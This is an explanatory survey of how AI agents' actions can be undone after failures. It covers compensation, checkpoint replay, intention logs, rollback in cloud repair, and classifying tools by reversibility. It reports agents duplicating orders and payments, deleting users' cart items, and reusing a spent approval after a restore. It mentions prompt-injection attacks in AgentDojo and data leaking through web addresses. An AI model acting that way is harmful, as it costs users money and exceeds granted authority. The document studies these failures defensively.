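Perera and colleagues chose this assumption because the opposite one would interrupt a lot of harmless work. Many tools, such as one that prints text on a screen, have no compensation and need none, and RAC would stop with an error each time it reached one. They suggest letting the user decide or asking a model whether an action has side effects. Tool makers could also label each tool as harmless, reversible or irreversible, which would at least distinguish printing from booking a hotel.

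Guessing, on the other hand, can lead RAC to run the wrong compensation. For example, the model might pick a tool that cancels all of a customer's reservations at the hotel, including a family holiday booked months earlier. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime system for agents, treats any compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation. Under this rule, permission to book a room would not automatically include permission to cancel one.

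Other losses can occur even when every tool has a correct compensation:

- **Timeouts:** If the car booking times out but goes through, RAC records it as failed. Since rollback covers only completed calls, the customer keeps paying for the car.
- **Failed cancellations:** In the published algorithm, rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. If the flight cancellation fails, RAC never tries to cancel the hotel that the agent booked before it.
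- **Fees:** RAC does not consider what a cancellation costs. WSO2 acknowledges this and advises taking significant fees into account when planning the task.
- **Unnecessary cancellations:** RAC rolls back everything. If it does not find an alternative to the car, it cancels the flight and the hotel too, even if the customer would rather travel without a car.

Perera and colleagues defend full rollback by arguing that RAC has already attempted retries and alternatives, so undoing only part of the work is unlikely to help. But the most important choice then depends on a search for a substitute tool. An agent without RAC could look at the whole trip and consider whether the customer needs a car at all, whereas an agent with RAC regains control only after the cancellations. BPEL scopes and the 2007 ARTS design both allowed a system to undo one part and keep the rest. Perera and colleagues consider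 partial rollback worth exploring but difficult to add without changing the agent's code.

WSO2 limits its guarantee to actions that someone can reverse or compensate and to failures that the software can detect. The guarantee therefore does not cover a car booked for the wrong week, unless another check detects the mistake.

### Later tests of recovery

Few studies still address how to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Two studies from late 2026 measured how well agents recover without rollback.

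Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked at failures that arose naturally, whereas most experiments introduce them on purpose. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents write short programs to get things done. One program may add an item to a cart, create an address and place an order. If it crashes at the order, the item and the address remain, and the agent receives only an error message. In about 71% of such cases, the agent wrote a new program that repeated the earlier changes. (Perera and colleagues had left AppWorld out of their tests because they believed that its tasks only read data.)

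Trofimov and Novikov compared the database before and after the recovery in a sample of 200 cases. They confirmed partial changes in 145 cases and could judge the outcome in 143 of those. The recovery did harm in 30. After weighting the sample to match the full collection, they estimate the rate of harm at 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Twenty of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, such as an order. Six made a new mistake, such as buying the wrong product, and four deleted things unrelated to the task. In three of those four, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. None of the 30 agents repaired the damage by the end of the run.

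These deletions show why compensation needs an accurate log. To remove its own item from the cart, an agent has to know which items were already there. The logging software also has to identify each action without relying on the model's labels. In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked a small model to label each operation so that the software could recognise repetitions. The model gave the same operation a new label when it retried, and harm did not measurably decrease. RAC avoids this problem because its software, not the model, records each call.

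Newer models may do better. Only nine of the 200 cases came from models released in 2026, and one small open model accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases. Trofimov and Novikov also cite an experiment in which the tau2-bench scorer accepted a duplicated refund. An agent may therefore have left side effects even when it succeeded on that benchmark, including in RAC's evaluation.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) included two more recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. It ran each business task twice, once normally and once with a fault, and measured recovery only where the normal run succeeded. Without a fault, the models completed 79% of the tasks. When the remote system made a change but its reply got lost, simply retrying led to a correct result in only 21% of cases and left duplicates in 58% of all trials.

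Another method kept a local journal of the agent's changes, much like RAC's log, and recovered in 22% of cases. The small difference is unsurprising, because the journal had no compensating tools and could not check the state of the remote system. When all the servers recognised repeated requests by their identifiers, recovery rose to 97%. For lost replies, preventing the duplicate therefore works much better than trying to recover with a log alone.

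Preventing duplicates does not help if an operation stops halfway. Sah and colleagues tested this with four tasks in which one operation makes several changes. Retrying, request identifiers and the journal all failed every time. Checking the remote state before retrying recovered 26% of cases, all in one cloud task where the agent could see which part already existed. In a task with Git, a version-control program, the interrupted operation left behind a lock file that nothing removed, and the file blocked every further attempt.

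Compensation might have helped here, but Sah and colleagues left sagas out because the tools had no registered compensations. They also did not test faults during a compensation. Neither study tested RAC or SagaLLM, so the only head-to-head evidence is still the small comparison in the RAC paper itself.

### Holding actions back

Two other systems try to reduce the need for compensation by delaying an action's outside effects. In *Cordon* (2026), the agent can change local data during the task, but the software holds back outside effects until it has checked the whole task, and discards them if the check fails. *Atomix* (2026) separates making a tool call from making its effects final. Its motivating example is an email, which compensation cannot recall once it has been sent.

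For the trip, the software could wait until all the bookings have succeeded before it sends an email telling the customer's colleagues when to expect them. Bookings are harder to delay, because a hotel's last room may go to someone else while the agent is still looking for a car. Provisional bookings would solve this, but only if the hotel offers them.

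## Restoring a saved state

Rollback, unlike compensation, returns to an earlier saved state, or checkpoint, and continues as though the later steps had never happened. However, a checkpoint usually saves only the agent's state, not the state of the world it acts on.

An agent's internal state consists of its context (the text that the model reads before each choice), its longer-term memory and its plan. Suppose the software saves all three after the hotel booking and restores them when the car booking fails. The agent's context again ends with the hotel, but the airline still has the flight booking. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, divide state into three kinds, where the orchestrator is the software that hands out tasks to agents:

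| State | Who can see it | Can software revert it? | Can software reproduce it after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's context and private files | Only the agent | Yes, from a snapshot | The files, but not the context |
| The orchestrator's plan and task list | The orchestrator | Yes | Yes, from its log |
| Outside systems, such as bookings and databases | Everyone | Only if the change is still provisional; otherwise it needs compensation | Only if the operation is idempotent |

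The context is hard to reproduce because it contains the model's earlier output. If an agent crashes after comparing six hotels but before saving anything, its replacement has to compare them again and may choose a different one.

### How workflow engines resume after a crash

Mainstream programming languages have no general way to save a running program's position and variables. Durable workflow engines get around this by running the program again. Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues (2021), in *Durable Functions*, describe how Microsoft's engine of that name does so. A developer writes the process as ordinary code, the orchestration, which calls separate programs, or activities, to do the actual work. For the trip, recovery works like this:

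1. The orchestration calls the hotel activity. When the activity finishes, the engine adds its result to a history in permanent storage. It does the same for the flight.
2. The machine crashes before the car booking starts.
3. Another machine starts the orchestration again from its first line.
4. When the code calls the hotel activity, the engine returns the recorded confirmation without booking anything. It does the same for the flight.
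5. The code has now reached the point of the crash with all its variables intact, and it goes on to book the car.

The same method lets the engine clear a waiting process from memory and rebuild it later. *Serverless Workflows with Durable Functions and Netherite* (2021) describes this as particularly important for long-running workflows. For example, the process handling a trip can wait three days for the customer's answer without occupying a machine.

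Replay works only if the code makes the same choices each time. Suppose an orchestration books the flight first if it runs before noon, and the hotel first if it runs later. If it starts at 11:59 and replays at 12:01, it tries to book the hotel first, but the history shows a flight booking. Inside the orchestration, developers therefore have to read the clock and generate random numbers through functions whose results the engine records. Histories also must not grow too long, because long ones make replay slow.

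Burckhardt and his colleagues proved that this design hides crashes from the application. They defined an ideal system, in which nothing fails and every step happens exactly once, and a realistic one, in which machines can crash and two machines may run the same step. When a machine finishes a step in the realistic system, it submits the new state and any outgoing messages together. The storage system accepts them only if the old state and the incoming messages still match those the machine started with, so if two machines run the same step, only one can succeed. Their main theorem is that every run of the realistic system corresponds to some run of the ideal one. A second theorem extends this result to replay if the orchestration is deterministic.

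The proof leaves out calls to outside services. The ideal system includes them, but the realistic one does not, because a retry could visibly duplicate a call. *Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (2021) identifies the key assumption that everything observable sits in one store that the engine can update atomically. An airline's database is outside that store, so the theorem covers the record of the trip's progress but not the bookings themselves. If the airline charges $600 and the machine crashes before submitting the result, the engine finds no result in the history and runs the flight activity again.

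In a fixed workflow, the second attempt can carry the same request identifier, so the airline can recognise it.

### Replay with a language model

An agent restored from a saved state may make different choices than it did before, because a model makes them rather than orchestration code that would repeat them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that this happens even with the model's temperature set to zero, because rounding differences in GPUs can change the output.

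A partial solution is to treat each model call like an activity and record its output, so that replay uses the recorded output instead of calling the model again. Mraz and colleagues recommend logging every model output and tool response for this reason. If a crash destroys a model output before the software records it, the software calls the model again, which does no harm as long as nothing has acted on the lost output.

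Recording the model's choices does not protect the tool calls, though, because a crash can still happen after the airline makes a charge but before the system records it.

Frameworks such as LangGraph save checkpoints of the conversation. If an agent resumes from one, the model makes every later choice afresh.

### A crash after a payment

Suppose the customer's agent is about to pay for the flight:

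| Time | Event | Payment in the agent's context | Charged by the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The software saves a checkpoint | None | $0 |
| 10:01 | The agent pays | $600 | $600 |
| 10:02 | The agent crashes before the next checkpoint | Lost | $600 |
| 10:03 | The software restores the checkpoint | None | $600 |
| 10:04 | The agent pays again | $600 | $1,200 |

Nothing malfunctions after 10:02. The restored agent sees an unpaid flight and reasonably pays for it. A timeout would at least warn an agent that something may have gone wrong with the payment, but a restored agent has no reason to check. If the model also generates a new reference number for the payment, the airline treats it as a new purchase.

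Zheng and colleagues reproduced duplicate transfers after a restore, using a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent ran in Claude Code, a programming tool, with Qwen3-32B as the model. It made a transfer, crashed when another service sent a malformed reply, and resumed from a checkpoint just before the transfer. All ten trials produced a duplicate, while ten trials without a checkpoint produced none. The test used one model and placed the checkpoint at the worst point, and it didn't measure how often such crashes occur.

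A survey of 12 agent frameworks found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users of one framework had reported repeated charges, and users of another had reported emails sent twice. The documentation for Google's framework warns that rewinding a session can't undo its effects on outside systems.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves one expensive fare and the agent buys the ticket. If the agent is then restored to a checkpoint from before the purchase, the approval appears unused in its context, and the agent might use it to buy a different ticket. In the experiment, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

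The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose is to record irreversible effects and consult the record before repeating a step. Their design, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools. It logs the name and arguments of each irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details that vary between attempts, such as reference numbers, and concentrating on those that express a purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

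- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the old response and does not run the call.
- If the purpose differs, for example because the agent now wants another airline, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent the log. The agent has to declare explicitly that it is starting a new branch of the task.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent first.

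The log has to be stored outside the checkpoint so that it survives the restore. With the log, the agent at 10:04 would receive the confirmation from 10:01 and go on to the car.

Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested ACRFence. The comparing model could wrongly let a duplicate through or suppress a second ticket that the customer wanted for a colleague. ACRFence also has no response to return if the crash comes after the charge but before the response reaches the log.

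In *Agent libOS*, the software records each call before sending it. If a crash leaves no confirmed outcome, the call keeps the status "unknown". The software may request a receipt if the provider supports this, but it must not resend the call or treat the missing reply as proof that nothing happened. It can then flag the task as needing attention.

### Recovering from a log of intentions

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) describes a design from Meta that builds the whole agent around such a log. The agent first logs the model's next action as an intention. One or more "voters", which can be fixed rules or language models, then decide whether to allow it. If they approve it, a separate component carries it out and logs the result. Since each agent handles one intention at a time, a crash leaves at most one action whose outcome is uncertain.

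When the component restarts, it adds a note to the log instead of repeating that action. The model then reads the log and proposes ways to find out how far the action got. After the crash at 10:02, for instance, the log would contain an intention to pay $600 but no result, and the model could look up the booking on the airline's website. Depending on what it finds, it completes or undoes the action. These recovery steps go through the same log and votes.

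Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on a task that computed a checksum, a short code that identifies a file's contents, for each of 2,000 folders. They ran the task repeatedly and stopped the eighth run, the first to exceed three minutes. A recovery agent then read the log, with instructions to avoid repeating work and to fix any obvious cause of slowness. It found 1,184 finished folders in the output file. It also found that the old program listed and sorted every file on a slow network drive, and it replaced that part. This took 31 seconds, and the remaining 816 folders then took 0.36 seconds.

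This was a single run, and the task was easy to resume because the output file showed exactly which folders were finished and repeating one would have done no harm. A payment, by contrast, may leave no evidence that the agent can read. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that recovery by a model can't guarantee a clean result.

The votes can also stop an agent from finishing ordinary tasks. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data, fixed rules blocked all the unwanted actions but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the rules, raised the share to 78.4%. Rules that are too strict could also block a recovery step and leave the work half finished.

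### Undoing repairs that make matters worse

Some external systems do let software restore an earlier state. On cloud platforms, for example, an operator describes the desired state, such as three copies of a program, and the platform keeps adjusting itself until it matches. Restoring an earlier state then mostly means resubmitting the old description.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use this to let agents repair cloud services without supervision. One agent detects failures, a second diagnoses them, a third attempts repairs and a fourth undoes repairs that don't work. The system measures how bad a state is from the number of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines, each with its own weight:

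**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The repair agent saves the current state and runs up to 20 commands. If the severity afterwards is no higher than before, it keeps the repair. If it is higher, or the whole system has crashed, the undo agent restores the saved state. Three of the paper's examples show how this works:

| Repair | Severity before | During | After | Decision |
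|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a faulty machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Keep |
| Upgrade a program | 15 | 22 | 11 | Keep |
| Install a faulty version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undo, back to 15 |

A repair can therefore pass through a worse state on the way to a better one. Chen and colleagues prove that between repairs, the severity never exceeds its initial value. This holds because reading data changes nothing, a repair that the agent keeps does not raise the severity, and undoing a repair returns the severity to its previous value.

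The proof assumes that only one agent at a time can change anything and that undoing restores the saved state exactly. To meet the second condition, the software records every change and the state before it on a stack, and the undo agent mechanically reverses the changes from latest to earliest. The software rejects commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup drive instead of deleting it.

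STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks of cloud failures, in tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to its ability to undo a repair and try another.

The guarantee covers only the moments between repairs, and customers still experience the outage while the severity climbs from 15 to 30. The measure also counts only what the monitoring detects, so a repair that cleared the alerts by discarding customers' orders would still satisfy the guarantee. The designers concede that it is difficult to exactly undo changes to data inside applications and interactions with outside systems.

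Rollback can also be built into the tool. In *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026), agents had to change the configuration of a live test network. They failed in all six trials with a raw command line, but succeeded in all six, at about a tenth of the cost, with an interface that accepted a structured request, checked the result and rolled back if necessary. A difference this consistent would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the structured interface also meant the agents didn't have to issue individual commands, so rollback may explain only part of the improvement.

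### Keeping the lesson of a failed attempt

A complete rollback returns an agent's context to exactly what it was, so the model may well make the same mistake again.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rollback-Induced Reflection, a method that restores both the environment and the agent's context but keeps a separate memory outside the checkpoint.

The first is when to go back. The agent can ask for a rollback, but this only triggers a review by a second call to the model. Reviews also take place at intervals, which shorten when the last review found signs of trouble:

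**next interval = shortest + (1 − urgency) × (longest − shortest)**

By default, reviews are four to eight steps apart, so an urgency of 0.75 leads to another review after five steps.

Next, to decide how far back to go, the model finds the stretch of the task that probably contains the mistake. Within that stretch, it looks for the latest checkpoint before the obstacle appeared, to preserve as much good work as possible.

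Finally, the software keeps in memory the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. It keeps nothing about the agent's current situation, because the rollback can make that information false. Suppose an agent in a simulated house takes a key from a drawer and later gets stuck. The rollback puts the key back in the drawer, so "The key is in the drawer" is worth keeping, but "I have the key" is now false.

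Yu and colleagues tested the method on household tasks, science experiments and general research questions. These are the average success rates:

| Model | No recovery method | Best of four other recovery methods | Rollback-Induced Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

On the science tasks, rollback and reflection worked best together. With DeepSeek-V3, an agent without recovery succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4% and reflection alone to 70.5%, but using both raised it to 76.8%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. Rolling back more often did not help. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per task and succeeded in only 53.5%, while the new method averaged less than one rollback per task.

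All this depends on an environment that can return to an earlier state. The household and science tasks ran in simulators, and the software restored the agent's own files for the research questions. An agent can't reset a booking website this way. An agent booking the trip could still remember what it learned, for example that the car company has no cars that week, but it would have to cancel the flight in the usual way.

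### Several agents at work

Rollback becomes riskier when agents share files or databases. Suppose one agent books flights, another books hotels, and both write to the same itinerary file. The software saves the file at 10:00. The flight agent adds a flight at 10:01, and the hotel agent adds a hotel confirmation at 10:02. If the flight agent then fails and the software restores the 10:00 version, the hotel confirmation disappears along with the flight. The room is still booked, but no record of it remains, so nobody will cancel it. A user of the programming tool Cursor reported that undoing one agent's changes also reverted those of unrelated agents.

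STRATUS avoids this by letting only one agent make changes at a time, which is safe but slow. Mraz and colleagues want agents to work in parallel and propose that the orchestrator track each task's "footprint", everything the task reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. To undo a task, the orchestrator would reverse only that task's writes and then deal with any tasks that had read them. For example, if the hotel agent chose an airport hotel after reading that the flight lands at midnight, undoing the flight booking would affect the hotel booking too, but an agent booking a restaurant for the following week could carry on. Each task would have an identifier that every tool receives. Identifiers could nest, so the orchestrator could undo a sub-agent's work without undoing the task that started it.

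These are cascading aborts, as in database transactions, but here they may be avoidable. Instead of undoing the hotel booking, the orchestrator could show the hotel agent what has changed and let it decide whether the booking still makes sense. However, nobody knows an agent's footprint in advance. Recording everything the agent reads is a safe approximation, but agents read much that they never use, so the orchestrator would flag many false conflicts.

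Mraz and colleagues measured how often agents interfere with each other's work, using four programming tasks and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One task was removing an obsolete feature from Django, a toolkit for building websites. When agents worked one after another, they made no errors. When they worked in parallel in the planned order, they took about 40% less time, but some agents overwrote each other's files or relied on code that another had deleted. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model to find the missing dependencies. The corrected plan succeeded with both models and ran 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence. The experiment supports tracking dependencies, but it did not include undoing an agent's work.

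Another option is to give each agent its own copy of the files. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data analysis system in which an agent explores the data, writes and runs code, and has the result checked. Only results that pass the check enter the shared workspace. If a result fails, the software discards the attempt's files and sends the checker's comments to the next attempt. Agents that build something together work on separate branches and merge them regularly. When agents compete to solve the same problem, their work stays separate until the software picks a winner. The paper reports a 10.6% improvement over leading agents, including Claude Code, but this figure is for the whole system and is only weak evidence of how well rollback works.

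Giving each agent its own copy of the code makes it easy to discard one agent's work, but it doesn't prevent every conflict. Suppose one agent finds that nothing uses a function and deletes it, while another sees the function in its own copy and writes new code that calls it. The agents edited different files, so the copies merge without a warning, and the program breaks because the new code calls a function that no longer exists.

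Hotels and airlines don't offer separate copies. Mraz and colleagues argue that outside services will have to change, because their builders designed them for people, who make few requests and usually intend them. They want services to accept a task's identifier and reverse everything done under it, to make changes provisional until the agent confirms them, and to state whether and how each operation can be reversed. A service could also make a change conditional on what the agent saw earlier, such as booking a seat only if it still costs $600. Since an agent's task can take hours, provisional changes would need an expiry time. If it is too short, the hotel releases the room while the agent is still looking for a car, and if it is too long, abandoned tasks keep rooms from other guests.

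## Actions that cannot be undone

Compensation and rollback do not work for steps that nothing can reverse or make up for. For example, an agent cannot recover the money spent on a non-refundable ticket, take back an email that a colleague has read, or restore a deleted file that has no copy. Database researchers encountered this problem in the early 1990s and dealt with it by controlling when such steps happen.

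### Compensatable, pivot and retriable steps

The problem came up in transactions that ran across several independent databases. Each database could commit or abort its own part without asking the others, so nobody could enforce all-or-nothing behaviour from outside. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues had already proposed mixing steps that have a compensation with steps that have none. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, built recovery on compensation and retrying. As Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, explain, Mehrotra's group identified the transactions for which this works. Every step has to belong to one of these classes, and at most one step can be a pivot:

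- **Compensatable:** the step has a compensation, which will succeed if the system keeps trying.
- **Retriable:** the step itself will succeed after a finite number of attempts.
- **Pivot:** the step is neither. An airline won't take back a non-refundable ticket, and no number of attempts will produce a seat on a full flight.

Zhang and colleagues use a bank transfer to show how the classes differ. The bank can compensate for a withdrawal by putting the money back, but the withdrawal may fail because the account is empty. A deposit always succeeds eventually, since accounts have no upper limit, but the recipient may spend the money before the bank tries to take it back. A transfer should therefore withdraw first and deposit second.

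The general rule is to commit the compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If a step fails before the pivot commits, the process can always undo its earlier steps. Once the pivot commits, the process can always finish, because the remaining steps will eventually succeed if retried. A second pivot would break this guarantee, because it might fail after the first had succeeded, leaving the process unable to undo its work or finish.

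Suppose the customer's $600 flight is now non-refundable, the hotel still charges $100 for a cancellation, and the car company charges nothing. A safe order for the trip would be:

| Step | Class | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the car | Compensatable | Stop, with nothing to undo |
| 2. Book the hotel | Compensatable | Cancel the car |
| 3. Buy the flight | Pivot | Cancel the hotel and the car |
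| 4. Email the itinerary to the customer | Retriable | Try again |
| 5. Record the expense | Retriable | Try again |

This way, the customer can lose at most the hotel's $100 fee. In the original order of hotel, flight and car, canceling the trip because no car was available would cost $700, since the airline would keep the whole fare.

*Atomicity and Isolation for Transactional Processes* (Schuldt, Alonso and colleagues, 2002) allows a process to have more than one pivot, provided that after each pivot there is at least one path made up only of retriable steps. The process may try riskier paths first and fall back on that one if they fail. The travel agency could then buy the flight before it looks for a car. If no car is available, it would try a shuttle bus, and if the bus is full, it would tell the customer to take a taxi. Sending that message is retriable, so the process can always finish,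 as long as the customer accepts a taxi.

A reservation can turn an uncertain step into a retriable one. In an example from Schuldt and colleagues, a customer buys digital goods and already holds the encrypted files. The bank checks the payment details and sets the money aside before a payment coordinator, a third party that both sides trust, releases the keys. The transfer may then need several attempts, but it can't fail for lack of funds. Similarly, if a car company promises to hold a car for a trip until six o'clock, the booking can be retried until then without failing for lack of a car.

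A pivot also has to wait until no one else can withdraw the information it depends on. Schuldt and colleagues describe a factory where one process designs and tests a product while another reads the parts list and manufactures it. Manufacturing can't be undone, so production has to wait until the design has passed its test, even though the parts list is available earlier. Likewise, an agent should wait to buy a non-refundable ticket to a conference if another agent is still trying to get the customer a place there.

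### Why an agent cannot give the same guarantee

Schuldt and colleagues represent a process as a tree of all its possible paths. Before the process first runs, a designer can check the tree to confirm that every pivot is followed by a path that is guaranteed to succeed. An agent that chooses its steps as it goes has no such tree to check. It may buy a flight and only then read that the destination requires a visa, which the consulate might refuse. The visa application, which is neither compensatable nor retriable, then has to come after the ticket purchase.

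The class of a step can also change while the agent works. A hotel booking is compensatable until the cancellation deadline. If the deadline is six and the agent is still comparing flights at seven, the booking has become a second pivot even though the agent did nothing to it. A workflow designer can set a timer for this, but an agent has to notice the deadline in the hotel's terms and remember it.

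If a model writes the whole plan first, as in SagaLLM, software can check the order of the steps. The check no longer helps if the model has to replan after it has already acted, for example by buying a ticket.

The software can still apply part of the rule one call at a time, by delaying the pivot and checking before it. This only requires identifying the next call as irreversible. The agent would first do everything that only reads data, such as looking up visa rules, fares and available cars. It would then make the bookings it can cancel, and buy the ticket last. Just before the purchase, the software could prompt the agent to list the remaining steps and what it would do if each one failed. If the list includes a visa application with no alternative, the agent should delay the purchase.

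This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an agent that overlooks the visa will leave it off the list. While the agent waits, the fare may also rise or the last seat may sell.

### Classifying tools by reversibility

To hold back irreversible calls, software has to recognise them. Perera and colleagues' recovery system, RAC, assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make the opposite assumption and treat any call they can't classify as irreversible. They drew up five classes and assigned one to each of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol:

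| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
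| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or make up for the effect | Never act autonomously | 115 |

An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards, because the recipient may already have read it.

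Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 (57%) fell into R4. The label reflects the broadest effect a tool can have, so a tool that can run any database command is R4 even if an agent uses it to correct a single typo. Additional rules lower the class for particular arguments. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools, not how often agents use them. The 57% therefore doesn't mean that most agent actions are irreversible.

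In the Model Context Protocol, tool makers can attach hints stating whether a tool only reads, is destructive, and reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison, and for 118 the result differed from the label they had assigned. The hints were stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. Ten tools they had labelled irreversible carried the "read-only" hint. The hints also cannot express compensation, so they never lead to R2, the class that would suit most bookings. If an operator requires approval for R2 and above, using hints instead of labels changes whether approval is needed for 61 tools.

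The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 kept their draft class, 67 moved to a higher one and six moved to a lower one. Some of the differences came from an unclear rule about whether an incidental notification counts as disclosure. Until several people have rated the tools independently, the figure of 115 is only a rough indication.

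Such a scheme might spare people from approving harmless actions. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi counted the calls that would have required approval under different policies in 2,158 recorded agent runs. The runs came from tau2-bench and from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the policy based on the five classes would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes.

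The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the policy triggers a request for every action ranked R2 or higher, and few tools that change anything rank lower. Saving a copy before changing a file can lower an edit to R1, but this removed only one request from the runs without an attack.

The new policy did better on attacks. In 29 runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular call. The new policy would have stopped at all 29 calls, compared with 18 for the simple rule. The 11 extra stops all depend on treating a web page request as a possible leak, which makes sense because an agent can pass on stolen data in a web address. If the policy treats these requests as ordinary reading, it also stops at only 18 calls.

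All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models may act differently. The recordings also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

### Restoring files that others have changed

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether saved copies really allow an agent's edits to be undone. In the simplest case, an agent edits a file, a colleague edits it afterwards, and someone then wants to remove the agent's edit. They compared three ways of doing this on four versions of a small text file:

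| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Works | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore it only if the file has not changed since | Works | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Merge, removing only the agent's edit | Works | Works | Stops and leaves the file alone |

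All four versions gave the same results. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file, so a test that checked only for the original would have counted the lost work as a success. When the software could not save a copy, it did not apply the edit.

Other undo commands failed in similar ways. In Git, stepping back one commit (a saved set of changes) normally removes the agent's commit, but if a colleague had committed something in the meantime, it removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The software undid changes to existing rows more safely by restoring the old value only if the row still held the value the agent had written.

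These were small tests on prepared files, with one edit at a time, so they are weak evidence of how often an undo fails in practice. They do show that a single reversibility label for a tool can be too coarse. For example, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. To tell whether unsaved text could be recovered, an agent about to close a tab would need to know which browser and which kind of editor it was using.

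### Looking for an inverse before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take the current state into account as well as the tool. Their software looks for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it:

1. A person writes down in advance how the tools in one field, such as airline bookings, can reverse each other's effects.
2. Before each call that would change something, the software rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls.
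3. It searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the call and gives each step a score between 0 and 1.
4. The lowest score counts for the whole sequence. If it is below 0.80, or if there is no complete sequence, the software blocks the call.

Each score starts from a weight, which expresses how confident the person is in the entry. An exact inverse receives the full weight. So does an inverse that works only under some condition, provided that the condition holds at the time. For a compensation that leaves some loss, such as a cancellation fee, the formula is:

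**score = weight × (1 − loss)**

POLAR gives irreversible actions and effects on the outside world a score of 0. Suppose cancelling a hotel booking has a weight of 0.95. With a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the agent may book the room, but a loss of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.76 and the software blocks the booking. The loss is a judgement made in advance, not an amount in dollars. POLAR doesn't test the inverse action, so a high score doesn't prove that the undo would work.

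Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on tau2-bench with six mostly small models, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and field. The table summarises how the average reward, which can range from 0 to 1, changed in each field:

| Field | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.12 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.24 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
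| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.06 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations, mainly for weaker models on the airline tasks. The two models that did best on those tasks without POLAR did worse with it. In retail, the software most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are ordinary customer requests. GPT-OSS-120B's retail reward fell by more than half, from 0.455 to 0.213.

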